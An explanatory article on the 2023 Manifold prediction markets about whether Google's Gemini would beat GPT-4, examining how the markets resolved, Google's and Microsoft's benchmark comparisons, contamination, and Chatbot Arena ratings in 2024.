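# Manifold markets from 2023 on whether Google's Gemini would beat GPT-4

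## What the markets asked and what traders expected

In 2023, users of Manifold, a prediction market site where people bet play money on questions written by other users, traded on whether Google's coming Gemini model would beat GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model. Google announced in May 2023 that it was working on Gemini and launched the first versions on 6 December. At least half a dozen markets related to the comparison, and their creators defined winning differently. Some used test scores or users' votes, while others used general opinion or the tasks in a single research paper. Traders were optimistic before the launch, at around 80% in the market with the best-known price, and less optimistic afterwards.

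### GPT-4 and the wait for Gemini

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. It is a large language model, a program that learns from a lot of text how to continue or answer what a user types. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it scored in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated Uniform Bar Examination, the test for new lawyers in much of the United States.

Google was a long way behind. Its newest model that May was PaLM 2, which the research group LMSYS had just added to Chatbot Arena, a public site that rates models from users' votes between two anonymous answers. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (2023) put PaLM 2 in sixth place with a rating of 1042, against 1225 for GPT-4. That gap implies voters would prefer GPT-4 about three times in four. Vicuna, a small open-source model, was rated 12 points higher than PaLM 2.

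Soon after Google announced Gemini in May 2023, a Manifold user opened the market *Will Google Gemini's parameter count be public?*, referring to the number of adjustable values inside the model. The market's description already called Gemini a suspected rival to GPT-4. In June, *Wired* ran a headline in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, promised that the company's next system would eclipse OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. SemiAnalysis, a firm that follows the chip industry, then published *Google Gemini Eats The World*, with "Gemini Smashes GPT-4 By 5X" in its headline. The 5X was an estimate of the computing power used in training. DailyAI's *Google's Gemini is expected to outperform GPT-4* pointed out that more computing power does not automatically make a better model and that Google had not yet published any performance figures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered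 the claims with a sarcastic tweet.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read weekly newsletter on AI, discussed the same estimates in *AI #27*, shortly before a US Senate forum on AI on 13 September 2023. Mowshowitz reported that Manifold gave Gemini an 82% chance of being released that year and a similar chance of being better than GPT-4 on release. Mowshowitz expected both to happen, mostly because of Google's resources, and thought that five times GPT-4's training compute by the end of the year, and twenty times a year later, was if anything a modest pace for a company of Google's size. But Mowshowitz added that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was still bad and that Google had been slow.

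In *(…using dumbassed prompts?)*, a long test of Gemini published after the largest version came out, the blogger Coagulopath recalled that autumn's rumours of a trillion parameters and of training methods from AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Coagulopath had bet on Gemini along with everyone else, thinking that a company with so much data, money and talent could hardly fail.

### How a Manifold market works

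Manifold's currency is mana, written Ṁ, and the site offered new users Ṁ1,000. Traders buy YES shares if they think an event will happen and NO shares if they doubt it. Each share pays Ṁ1 if its side wins and nothing if it loses, so a YES price of Ṁ0.80 corresponds to a probability of 80%. Buying YES raises that price and buying NO lowers it. In a market with few traders, a single bet can move the price a lot.

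Suppose a trader spends Ṁ80 on YES at 80% and gets 100 shares (ignoring the small price rise that the purchase causes). If the price then falls to 60%, the shares are worth Ṁ60, a paper loss of Ṁ20, or a quarter of the stake. The trader can sell and take that loss, or hold the shares, which will pay Ṁ100 if the answer is YES and nothing if it is NO. Someone who put the same Ṁ80 into NO at the start would have bought 400 shares at Ṁ0.20 each, and those would now be worth Ṁ160. The NO trader gains more from the 20-point fall than the YES trader loses because NO shares cost less at the start, so the same stake bought more of them.

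The user who writes a question, called its creator, normally also decides the outcome. This decision, called the resolution, can be YES, NO, a percentage, or N/A, which cancels the bets. For example, the creator of the parameter-count market promised to resolve it to 50% if Google revealed the size of some Gemini models but not others, and to N/A if no Gemini model had appeared by the end of 2025.

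Market creators set resolution criteria in advance but can revise them later. In *Did Google intentionally announce Gemini Ultra in a state barely outperforming GPT-4*, a Manifold market with ten traders, the creator asked about the etiquette of changing a question after people had bet. A trader replied that creators have a lot of leeway to bring a market closer to their original intent. Traders who bet on a loosely worded question are therefore partly predicting how its creator will interpret it.

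Manifold had a mixed record on GPT-4, which an employee of the site reviewed in *How well did Manifold predict GPT-4?* (2023). Prices in markets on the release date reacted quickly to news, and jumped when a Microsoft executive in Germany mentioned on 9 March that the launch was imminent. A market on whether Microsoft's new Bing chatbot was secretly running GPT-4 stayed at 50–60%, although it was. The worst miss was on the Monty Fall problem, a variant of the Monty Hall puzzle in which the host opens a door by accident. Traders grew steadily more confident that GPT-4 would solve it, partly because Bing had, but GPT-4 got it wrong. This is the closest precedent for the Gemini markets because traders were predicting what an unreleased model could do, not when it would be released. However, it is only one puzzle, and a Manifold employee chose it.

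### The markets

The table groups the main markets by the kind of evidence each creator meant to use. Prices are the last on record, and a dash marks a figure that is no longer available.

| Market | Evidence | Creator | Opened | Traders | Volume | Last known price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will Gemini be widely considered better than GPT-4 | General opinion | — | By November 2023 | — | — | About 80% (November 2023); about 60% (10 December 2023) if the forum market discussed below is the same one |
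| Will Google Gemini perform better (text) than GPT-4? | Benchmarks | hyperion | Before the launch | 46 | Ṁ6K | 55% |
| Gemini Ultra rated above a GPT-4 model on Chatbot Arena before 1 May 2024 | Arena rating | VictorsOtherVector | Probably after the launch | 48 | Ṁ17K | 90% |
| Any model rated above GPT-4 Turbo on Chatbot Arena before May 2024 | Arena rating | VictorsOtherVector | November 2023 or later | 15 | Ṁ2K | 97% |
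| Gemini rated above GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena before the end of 2024 | Arena rating | VictorsOtherVector | Uncertain | 11 | Ṁ1K | 85% |
| Will Google Gemini do as well as GPT-4 on Sparks of AGI tasks? | Task comparison | ShishBasuPalit | Before the launch | 25 | Ṁ732 | 76% |
| Will any group develop a GPT-4 competitor of comparable capability (text) by Oct. 2023 | Comparable capability in text | hyperion | Before October 2023 | 88 | Ṁ23K | 2% |

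The figures for VictorsOtherVector's markets come from Accrue, a site that gathers data on prediction markets and has a similar list for hyperion. Accrue puts dollar signs before the volumes, but they are in mana. The percentage next to the word "Resolved" is the market's last price, not its outcome. For example, Accrue lists hyperion's text market at 55%, but hyperion resolved it YES, according to a stored copy of the market's Manifold page.

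The exact opening dates do not survive, so the table gives limits inferred from the markets' wording. hyperion's criteria for the text market refer to Gemini's release as a future event. Manifold's *Will Google Gemini do as well as GPT-4 on Sparks of AGI* describes Gemini as a model in training, and a later edit specifies the largest version, Gemini Ultra. Google announced the name Gemini Ultra on 6 December 2023, so VictorsOtherVector's main market probably opened after that date, though creators can also rewrite titles. GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4, came out in November 2023, so the market that names it can be no older than that. The title of VictorsOtherVector's third market has no such clue.

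The 90% on Gemini Ultra is not evidence of what people expected in the summer of 2023, because traders had probably seen Google's own results by the time that market opened. The 97% is hardly about Google, since any company's model would count, including a new one from OpenAI. The 85% on Gemini by the end of 2024 should be at least as high as the 90%, because if Gemini Ultra passed GPT-4 before May, then Gemini had passed it before the end of the year. The last trades may have happened months apart, and eleven people may have been too few to correct a mistake. One title also requires beating "an" OpenAI GPT-4 model and the other just GPT-4. Chatbot Arena rated the versions of GPT-4 separately, so the choice of version could decide a bet. The Decoder's *Google releases new Bard Gemini model* reported that a new Gemini Pro model in Bard entered the ranking above the two older versions and below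 GPT-4 Turbo.

The "Sparks of AGI" market is named after a paper in which Microsoft researchers tested an early, unreleased version of GPT-4 on a wide range of tasks, such as drawing a unicorn in code. ShishBasuPalit planned to check whether Gemini could match that version on at least half of the tasks with available results. One trader called the question easy because Hassabis had been belittling ChatGPT since early in Gemini's training, and claimed to be holding back only to save mana for other bets. A developer's boasts about its own unfinished model are weak evidence, but traders had little other evidence in mid-2023.

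hyperion's earlier market gives some idea of what traders thought about timing. It was open to any group, not just Google, and it drew more traders and more mana than any other market in the table with known figures. Its last price was 2%. That number needs some care, because the price of any "by October" question sinks towards zero as October approaches and nothing happens. It does suggest that by the autumn traders saw no model, from Google or anyone else, that matched GPT-4 in text. Optimism about Gemini was optimism about a model that would be the first to catch up.

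These markets were all small. A larger Manifold market, *Will Google mostly catch up to OpenAI in LLM quality*, attracted 645 traders and about Ṁ100,000. A user based it on a podcast prediction of 22 December 2023. Its price was 34% in one stored copy, but this isn't comparable to the prices in the table because the question also required Google to neutralize ChatGPT's lead by the end of 2024.

### From 80% to 60%

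Google's launch on 6 December fell short of what traders had been waiting for. Google published results for Gemini Ultra, but the public could use only the middle-sized Gemini Pro, through Bard, with Ultra to follow in 2024. Business Insider's *The version of Google's Gemini you can use right now* noted that Pro did not beat GPT-4 even in Google's own technical paper. The independent evaluation *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023) likewise summarized Google's claims, which put Ultra ahead of GPT-4 on many tasks and Pro about level with the older GPT-3.5. Within days, Google also drew bad press for a demonstration video it had staged and edited.

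Coagulopath recalls a market called "Will Gemini be widely considered better than GPT-4" that peaked at about 80% in November. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt embedded a Manifold market in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Bouchard's *Google DeepMind releases Gemini* (2023) on 10 December, and wrote that it had gone from 80% to about 60%.

These are probably the same market, but this isn't certain because stored copies of the discussion are missing the embedded market and its title. The starting prices agree, and the user JWS, who had followed Greenblatt's link, described the question as technically about wider perception, which fits "widely considered". But JWS also thought the criteria came down to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and nothing in the title suggests that. A price near 80% is also weak evidence, since Mowshowitz had reported a similar figure months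 earlier for a question about superiority on release. Neither account gives the day the price fell. Some of the fall may have come before the launch, because *The Information* had reported on the Sunday before that Google planned to delay Gemini over trouble with non-English prompts.

Greenblatt was replying to a comment JWS had posted two days after the launch. JWS called the release disappointing because Google had put out a model inferior to GPT-4 along with an "I.O.U" for a better one. JWS wrote that some people who worried about AI risk had been confident Gemini would be substantially superior, and had not been sceptical enough of a company's marketing. JWS also argued that since a huge leap by Google would have made people expect human-level AI sooner, a letdown ought to make them expect it later.

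Greenblatt objected to the charge of overconfidence. JWS had linked the passage from *AI #27*, and Greenblatt did not think a figure of about 80% showed great confidence. Greenblatt later stopped defending Mowshowitz, who seemed "pretty wrong" on a second reading, but still defended Manifold. A move from 80% to 60% "doesn't seem like much of an update", so Greenblatt thought the market had not done too badly. JWS granted that the odds had moved by a decent amount but distrusted the question itself. JWS thought a score on GSM8K had almost nothing to do with being better, especially if some of the problems had leaked into the training data.

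Part of this disagreement is about how big 20 points is. At 80% the odds in Gemini's favour are 4 to 1, and at 60% they are 3 to 2. To move that far, a trader who updates by Bayes' rule needs news that is about 2.7 times as likely if Gemini will fall short as if it will win. That is a real shift, but traders still thought a YES more likely than a NO. A price at 80% can rise by at most 20 points but can fall by 80, so a disappointing launch could have lowered it much further than it did.

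Greenblatt's defence is weaker as a claim about accuracy. A small move shows that the launch did not surprise traders much, but it does not show whether they had judged Gemini well or were slow to give up on it. Nobody outside Google could have settled the matter on 10 December, because the model that was supposed to beat GPT-4 was not yet available to try.

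## Google's benchmark claims of December 2023

Until Gemini Ultra came out, outsiders could judge it only by test scores that Google had measured itself. On 6 December, Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in a launch post, *Introducing Gemini* (2023), that Gemini Ultra beat the best earlier results on 30 of 32 widely used academic benchmarks. Google released the details the same day in a long technical report, *Gemini* (2023).

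Not all of Gemini's 30 wins on 32 benchmarks were over GPT-4. Twenty of the benchmarks tested images, video or speech, and the previous record on these was often not OpenAI's. Mowshowitz noted that Google already held many of the video records, and that the speech results were for Gemini Pro, not Ultra. Google counted nine wins out of nine on images, although its own table shows an older Google model, PaLI-X, ahead on two of them. Google left PaLI-X out of the count because that model had been trained specifically for those tests.

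The other 12 benchmarks tested text and reasoning, which mattered most to the Manifold markets, and Google claimed wins on ten of them. Judging by the tables in the technical report, Gemini Ultra lost to GPT-4 on HellaSwag and to Google's older PaLM 2 on WikiLingua. Google reported GPT-4 scores for only ten of the 12, and Gemini Ultra led on nine of those under the test conditions Google chose for each.

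### The MMLU score

Google's most prominent claim was that Gemini Ultra scored 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. Pichai and Hassabis called it the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU, whose creators put expert performance at 89.8%. The launch post gave GPT-4's score as 86.4%.

The two scores came from different procedures. OpenAI had measured GPT-4's 86.4% in the 5-shot setting, where the model sees five solved examples before each question. Google had Gemini Ultra work through each question 32 times, writing out its reasoning before each answer. Google's results table labels this method CoT@32, where "CoT" stands for chain of thought and 32 is the number of attempts.

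The technical report gives MMLU scores for both models in both settings. At 5-shot, GPT-4 led by 86.4% to 83.7%. With CoT@32, Gemini Ultra led by 90.04% to 87.29%. Google obtained that GPT-4 score from its own tests through OpenAI's paid interface in November 2023. MMLU has about 16,000 questions, according to the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), so a gap of 2.7 points is more than 400 questions. Both gaps are too large to be luck, so which model scored higher depended on the method.

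Mowshowitz was suspicious that the score, 90.04%, was just above both the expert level and 90%. On 16,000 questions, the margin above 90% is six or seven correct answers. A slightly different method could easily have scored below 90%, though that doesn't prove that Google adjusted its method until the score passed.

### How the 32 attempts became one answer

Google named its method uncertainty-routed chain of thought. The model first writes out 32 chains of reasoning, each ending in an answer. If enough of the answers agree, the method uses the most common one. Otherwise, it uses what Google calls the greedy answer, the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability when it replies without written reasoning. Google tuned the required level of agreement separately for each model on a set of validation questions.

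Suppose the threshold is 60% (an invented figure). On one question, 24 of the 32 chains (75%) end in C, so the model's final answer is C. On another, 13 chains end in B, ten in C and nine in D. B would win a plain majority vote, but its 41% share is below the threshold. The model therefore answers directly, and its most likely answer becomes the final one, even if that is C.

In an appendix, Google compared this method with simpler ones. Gemini Ultra scored 84.0% with greedy answers, 85.0% with a plain vote among 32 chains, and 90.0% with routing. GPT-4 scored 84.2% with greedy answers and 87.3% with either the plain vote or routing.

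A method that only chooses between an 84% procedure and an 85% procedure can reach 90% if the two fail on different questions. For example, the chains might agree strongly on 80 of 100 questions, where the vote gets 76 right and the greedy answer 70. On the other 20, the vote gets nine right and the greedy answer 14. The vote alone then scores 85 and the greedy answer alone 84, but using the vote on the first group and the greedy answer on the second scores 76 + 14 = 90. This split is invented to match Google's totals, but something like it must have happened. Gemini Ultra's greedy answers were evidently better than its votes when its chains disagreed, while GPT-4's were not, so GPT-4 had nothing to gain from the method.

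Google tuned the threshold on separate questions and evaluated GPT-4 the same way, so the method did not give Gemini Ultra the answers. But Google devised the method, and it suited Gemini Ultra much better than GPT-4. Chan lists the choice of evaluation method among the ways developers make their own models look good.

The appendix also contains a comparison that drew less attention. With one greedy answer per question, Gemini Ultra scored 84.0% and GPT-4 scored 84.2%. OpenAI had reported a higher score for GPT-4, 86.4%, possibly because OpenAI tested the base model, before its chatbot training, while Google had access only to the public version.

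An ordinary user of Bard would not have got 32 attempts at each question. Mowshowitz wondered when chatbots would offer such methods as a built-in option. Models that reason at length before answering arrived in 2024. According to *From Medprompt to o1*, OpenAI's o1-preview did better on medical questions without special prompting than GPT-4 had with elaborate prompting.

### The other text benchmarks

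The conditions also differed on tests other than MMLU. The table gives the main text results that Google published for both models. The figures are percentages, except for DROP and WMT23, which have their own scales.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 83.7 | 86.4 | Same: 5-shot |
| MMLU | As above | 90.04 | 87.29 | Same: CoT@32 |
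| MATH | Competition mathematics | 53.2 | 52.9 | Same: 4-shot |
| BIG-Bench-Hard | Difficult reasoning tasks | 83.6 | 83.1 | Same: 3-shot |
| Natural2Code | Python problems written for Google | 74.9 | 73.9 | Same: no examples |
| WMT23 | Translation | 74.4 | 73.8 | Same: 1-shot |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 94.4 | 92.0 | Different: majority of 32 answers against 5-shot reasoning |
| HumanEval | Python problems | 74.4 | 67.0 | Different: fine-tuned model against base model |
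| DROP | Reading and arithmetic | 82.4 | 80.9 | Different: variable number of examples against three |
| HellaSwag | Common-sense sentence endings | 87.8 | 95.3 | Both 10-shot, but possibly different exposure to the test's sources |

Leaving MMLU aside, Gemini Ultra led in all four rows where the conditions matched, but never by more than a percentage point. GPT-4's 83.1% in one of these rows, BIG-Bench-Hard, may be too high, because parts of BIG-bench, the larger collection it comes from, accidentally got into GPT-4's training data. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* left out BIG-bench for this reason. Gemini Ultra's real lead on BIG-Bench-Hard may therefore be larger than the reported half a point.

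Google also tested the models on 150 recent questions from American mathematics competitions. Gemini Ultra solved 48 (32%) and GPT-4 solved 45 (30%). A different set of 150 questions could easily have reversed the order. Gemini Ultra's clearest lead under matched test conditions was on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, where it scored 79.0% and GPT-4 scored 74.5%.

Gemini Ultra's larger leads in English came under unequal test conditions. On GSM8K, Google took the majority answer from 32 attempts by Gemini Ultra, although GPT-4 scored 92% with "the same prompting technique", according to the text of the technical report. GPT-4 also had an advantage, because OpenAI had trained it on some of the benchmark's training problems. OpenAI advised readers to treat the score as between a true few-shot result and the result of training for the test.

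Gemini Ultra's biggest lead over GPT-4 was 7.4 points, on HumanEval. Some sceptics accepted this result. Roon, a commentator whom Mowshowitz quoted, thought the MMLU comparison was unfair but the HumanEval score was an actual improvement. However, Google had fine-tuned Gemini Ultra to follow instructions, while the GPT-4 score was OpenAI's March figure for the base model. Google itself ran GPT-4 on Natural2Code, a similar test with new problems, and Gemini Ultra's lead there was only one point.

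PaLM 2 also beat GPT-4 on DROP, scoring 82.0 with a variable number of examples. It was well behind GPT-4 on most of the other tests, so the DROP result probably depended heavily on the test conditions.

### HellaSwag and contamination

GPT-4's clearest win was on HellaSwag, where it scored 95.3% to Gemini's 87.8%. Google argued that such scores were unreliable because of contamination, in which test material, or text very close to it, leaks into a model's training data. The model can then do well partly from memory.

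Google tested how much contamination could matter by giving the Gemini models about a hundred extra training steps on extracts from the websites behind HellaSwag's training set. With one solved example in the prompt (1-shot), Gemini Ultra then scored 96.0% and Gemini Pro rose to 89.6%, while GPT-4 scored 92.3%. Google decided to report only its decontaminated 10-shot result for HellaSwag, and dropped another benchmark, LAMBADA, because of leaks.

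Mowshowitz took this as a strong hint that GPT-4 owed its 95.3% to contamination, but still found Gemini Ultra's score disappointing. The experiment shows that a little exposure to the right web pages can raise a score by several points, but not that GPT-4 had that exposure. OpenAI had checked its benchmarks for contamination by searching the training data for short strings of characters from the test questions. That method can miss slightly altered copies, as well as pages that resemble the test without containing its questions. Neither company published its training data, so outsiders could not determine whether contamination had raised GPT-4's score.

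### The critics and Google's reply

Critics noticed the MMLU mismatch within days. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why Are People Bashing Google Gemini if It's Better Than GPT-4?* called the comparison flawed but said people would have forgiven it if it had been the launch's only problem. It did more damage because the launch also included a staged demonstration video that had looked like a live conversation with Gemini.

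The Decoder thought the real news was that Gemini "barely beats GPT-4" and asked whether Google could not do better or language models were reaching their limits. In *Gemini vs. GPT4*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user patrickvonplaten listed only the results with comparable settings (5-shot MMLU, MATH, BIG-Bench-Hard and HellaSwag). Gemini Ultra won two by half a point or less and lost the other two by 2.7 and 7.5 points. The user concluded that it was "not really" better. This list was selective too, since it left out the matched CoT@32 scores, Natural2Code and the translation test. In the replies, another user pointed out that OpenAI had also reported its own scores and suspected that contamination had inflated them.

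Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, replied to the critics that the technical report, *Gemini*, contained the like-for-like comparison. He was right about MMLU, because all four scores were in the report's results table when Google first published it on 6 December. Google did not add them under pressure. But the launch post did not show all four, and the report's main text again compares 90.04% with an earlier best of 86.4%. Dean's defence also doesn't apply to GSM8K, HumanEval or DROP, where the report itself compares results obtained under different conditions.

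On MMMU, a test of questions about images, the launch post was fairer than the technical report. In the post, Pichai and Hassabis gave Gemini Ultra's score as 59.4%, from a single attempt. In the report's introduction, Google used 62.4%, from a vote among 32 attempts, and claimed a lead of more than five points over the previous best. The previous best was a single-attempt score of 56.8% by GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. With one attempt each, Gemini Ultra led by 2.6 points.

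As a rough overall measure, Mowshowitz averaged the scores on the benchmarks that also had a result for GPT-3.5. Gemini Ultra averaged 80.1, GPT-4 79.05 and GPT-3.5 61. Google's lead over GPT-4 was therefore about one point, whereas OpenAI had gained 18 points between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The average mixes matched and unmatched rows, so even the one-point lead overstates Gemini Ultra's advantage. Mowshowitz still expected GPT-4 Turbo to rank first for practical use with text.

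### Microsoft's answer

On 12 December Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, published *Steering at the Frontier* (2023), which reported a GPT-4 score of 90.10% on MMLU. That was 0.06 percentage points above Gemini Ultra's score, a difference of about ten questions.

Microsoft's researchers had adapted Medprompt, a prompting method they had developed for medical questions. On MedQA, a medical test, Microsoft reported 81.7% for GPT-4 with no examples, 83.9% with randomly chosen solved examples, and 87.3% when GPT-4 also wrote out its reasoning. Medprompt builds on this by replacing the random examples with ones similar to the question and combining the answers from several runs.

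On MMLU, Medprompt raised GPT-4's score from 86.4% to 89.1% with five runs per question and to 89.56% with 20. To beat Google's score, the researchers added a set of simpler prompts and a rule for combining the answers from those prompts with Medprompt's, and called the result Medprompt+. The rule relied partly on GPT-4's confidence score for each candidate answer. Microsoft acknowledged that the Gemini team had used a related idea. Microsoft published its scripts, but outsiders could not yet repeat the full method because OpenAI's public interface did not provide these confidence scores.

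Microsoft also reported that GPT-4 beat Gemini Ultra on six other benchmarks, mostly with simple prompts. GPT-4 scored 68.4% on MATH, against 53.2% for Gemini Ultra, and 87.8% on HumanEval, against 74.4%. These leads are much larger than the one on MMLU, and prompting does not explain them. Chan later read Microsoft's code and found that the researchers had simply used GPT-4 Turbo, the November 2023 version, whereas OpenAI's published HumanEval score was for the March model. A trader who asked whether Gemini Ultra wrote better code than "GPT-4" could therefore get opposite answers from the two companies' scores, which were for different versions of GPT-4.

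Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, rejected both companies' numbers in *Big Tech's LLM evals are just marketing*. Microsoft had no access to Gemini Ultra, so it could not know what Google's model would score with Medprompt+. Lambert argued that without that score the comparison was unfair and the numbers were marketing, not science. He made the same complaint about Google's chart and added that Google had an incentive to claim it had beaten OpenAI, because the claim could raise its share price.

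The objection is stronger against Microsoft than against Google. Google could buy access to GPT-4, and it ran GPT-4 on several tests under the same conditions as Gemini Ultra. Microsoft could only copy Google's scores for Gemini Ultra. Outsiders could not check those scores either, and neither company had much reason to look for the prompts that best suited its rival's model. The Decoder's *Microsoft puts GPT-4 ahead of Gemini Ultra again, using Google's own tricks* concluded that such small differences would hardly matter in practice and that the two models were on a par.

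### What the scores could show

Chan's advice on press releases is a reasonable way to read Google's results. Chan argues that specific claims about scores are almost always correct and that a large gap is good evidence that one model is better, but that a gap of less than one point means little, particularly when both models already do well. There is no good reason to think Google invented its figures, which put Gemini Ultra close to GPT-4 on a wide range of tests. No other company's model in Google's table came as close overall. This was real progress for Google, whose PaLM 2 had scored 78.4% on MMLU.

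The scores could not show which model was better in general. The ranking on MMLU depended on the evaluation method, and most of the other leads on text benchmarks were either very small or measured under unequal conditions. The full table gave readers in December reason to expect a close contest, which fits a market price of about 60% better than one of 80%.

Good benchmark results had also misled people about Google's models before. Chan recalls that Google said the original PaLM beat all publicly available models on many language tasks, but that people now generally consider it worse than the earlier GPT-3.5 for most uses. PaLM often did worse when it wrote out its reasoning, which readers of the announcement could not have known.

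Gemini Ultra was still unfinished when Google published its scores in December 2023. Pichai and Hassabis wrote that Google was still running safety checks and refining the model with human feedback, so it could still change before anyone outside Google compared it with GPT-4.

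## Chatbot Arena ratings and independent tests in 2024

In January 2024, users of Chatbot Arena ranked Google's chatbot Bard above two versions of GPT-4. Bard ran on Gemini Pro, the middle-sized Gemini model, and could search the web, while the GPT-4 entries could not. Gemini Ultra came out about two weeks later, but no Arena rating for it can be found. Outsiders learned about Ultra mostly from people who paid for it and tried it on their own questions.

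### How votes become ratings

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a question and sees answers from two models labelled A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists four voting buttons, which are A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. In *Chatbot Arena*, the post that announced the site, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) counted only votes cast while the names were hidden.

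LMSYS also filters out conversations that mention a model or its maker by name, since a visitor could ask a model who made it. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues reported in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, with 77% of the conversations in English. They found that the votes agreed well with experts' judgements. Because visitors write their own questions, contamination is much less of a problem than with a fixed test like HellaSwag. But the votes measure which answer people prefer, which isn't always the more accurate one.

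LMSYS borrowed its rating scale from chess. If model A has rating Ra and model B has rating Rb, the expected share of votes for A is:

1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

In August 2024, an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Pro had a rating of 1300 and OpenAI's GPT-4o had 1286. With a 14-point lead, Gemini's expected share of head-to-head votes is 1/(1 + 10^(−14/400)), or about 52%. A 100-point lead would give the stronger model 64%.

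At first LMSYS adjusted the ratings after every vote, as chess federations do after games, so recent votes counted for more. The day after Gemini's launch, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced a switch to the Bradley-Terry model, which uses all the votes together to find the ratings that make the results most probable, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. It can also compare models that have rarely been paired. Suppose X gets 60% of the votes against Y, and Y gets 60% against Z. Each pair is then about 70 points apart, so X is about 140 points above Z and would be expected to get 69% of the votes against it.

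The new method assumes that a model never changes, so LMSYS began to rate the versions of GPT-4 separately. The March 2023 version (0314) scored 1201 and the June version (0613) scored 1152. LMSYS was surprised and suggested that users might really prefer the older version, that the Arena's users might have changed over the summer, or that the older version might have benefited from never facing newer models. LMSYS put 0314 back on the site to collect new votes, and the model still looked strong in the first thousand.

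### Google's rise on the leaderboard

The table shows the main Google entries in 2024. A dash marks a vote count that is not available.

| Date in 2024 | Google's entry | Rating | Votes | OpenAI's models on the same leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 January | Bard (Gemini Pro) | 1215 | About 3,000 | Below GPT-4 Turbo, above 0314 and 0613 |
| Late March | Gemini Pro with web access | 1203 | 12,476 | GPT-4 Turbo 1251 and 1248 (two versions), 0314 1185, 0613 1158 |
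| Before August | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1261 | — | GPT-4o 1286 |
| 1 August | Gemini 1.5 Pro, experimental version | 1300 | — | GPT-4o 1286 |

Ratings are directly comparable only within one leaderboard, not between rows, because the whole scale can shift as models and votes are added. For example, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo was rated 1217 in December and 1251 in March, with no announced change to the model.

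Bard took second place on 26 January. Several outlets reported the rank, but the rating of 1215 comes from the technology site Geeky Gadgets and is less well documented. The Decoder warned that the result could still shift, since Bard had only about 3,000 votes while the GPT-4 models had up to 30,000. *The Multimodal Arena is Here!* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024), which presents a later LMSYS leaderboard for questions about images, gives GPT-4 Turbo a margin of error of about ten points either way on 3,385 votes, so Bard's margin in January was probably similar.

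In *Google Is About to Overtake OpenAI*, Romero (2024) found it remarkable that Google had matched GPT-4 without using Ultra. Oriol Vinyals, one of the Gemini project's leaders, called human evaluation "far superior" to academic tests, citing contamination, and hinted that Ultra might do better still. Soon afterwards, The Batch's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes, GPT-4 Biothreats, New Leaderboards* listed Bard third. A second version of GPT-4 Turbo, from January 2024, had probably entered the ranking above it.

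By late March the entry had four times as many votes and was still ahead of both older GPT-4 versions. Its 18-point lead over 0314 implies about 53% of the votes between the two, and its 45-point lead over 0613 implies 56%. Against the higher-rated GPT-4 Turbo, its expected share was only 43%. Tom's Guide's *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking* showed Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus leading the same leaderboard with 1253. Anthropic, not Google, therefore made the first model to push GPT-4 out of sole first place, although its two-point lead over GPT-4 Turbo was effectively a tie.

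Google's next model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was not yet in the Arena at that point. The programmer and blogger Willison (2024) noted on 10 April that it was now available in more than 180 countries through an API, an interface for programmers. It joined the leaderboard that spring. In June, Chou and colleagues rated it at 1171 on the image questions and GPT-4 Turbo at 1167, too close to rank one above the other. GPT-4o was well ahead at 1226. On the main leaderboard, Gemini 1.5 Pro was rated 1261 before August, according to The Digital Insider's *Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro dethrones GPT-4o*.

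On 1 August Google released the experimental version, which became the first Google model to top the ranking. OODA Loop reported ratings of 1300 for Gemini, 1286 for GPT-4o and 1271 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By then both companies had released newer models than the ones traders had bet on in 2023.

A later Gemini model scored 1344 in November 2024 and again took first place, but VentureBeat reported that it dropped to fourth when researchers controlled for answer length and formatting. Voters evidently reward presentation as well as content. Nobody had applied such a correction to the January ranking.

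Gemini Ultra does not seem to have been listed. Tom's Guide named it among the missing models in late March, and no later listing can be found. An entry dated 14 May was called "Gemini Advanced", the name of the subscription that had offered Ultra. But Google was moving subscribers to Gemini 1.5 Pro that month, so the entry probably wasn't Ultra.

One likely reason is that Ultra had no general API. A user in Google's developer forum wrote, in the thread *Gemini Ultra API Release*, that only some of Google's cloud customers had access. That would have made a listing harder but not impossible, since LMSYS's policy also allowed models that were available only as a service, and gave Bard as an example (LMSYS, 2024).

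### What Bard's second place measured

Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT finally has competition* (2024) noted that two entries for plain Gemini Pro, without Bard's web access, ranked ninth and twelfth on the January leaderboard. Bard should have ranked much closer to them if the Arena had been measuring only the underlying model.

Web search helps with questions about recent events, prices or obscure facts, where a model without it has to rely on what it learned in training. Even occasional help can produce a small ratings lead. For example, if Bard and GPT-4 were equally good on 90% of questions, and Bard won 80% of the votes on the other 10% because it could look up the answer, Bard would win 53% of all votes, a lead of about 21 points. These figures are invented, but Bard's actual lead over GPT-4-0314 in March was only 18 points.

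Coagulopath's test of Gemini Ultra in February gives a small example of the effect. The blogger asked a single question, of a kind that suits a search engine, requesting historical events involving Italians in years divisible by five. With web search, Ultra got six or seven right and two or three wrong. Without it, Ultra got three right and nine wrong. Coagulopath put GPT-4's usual accuracy at about 75%, so search brought Ultra from far behind GPT-4 to roughly level with it.

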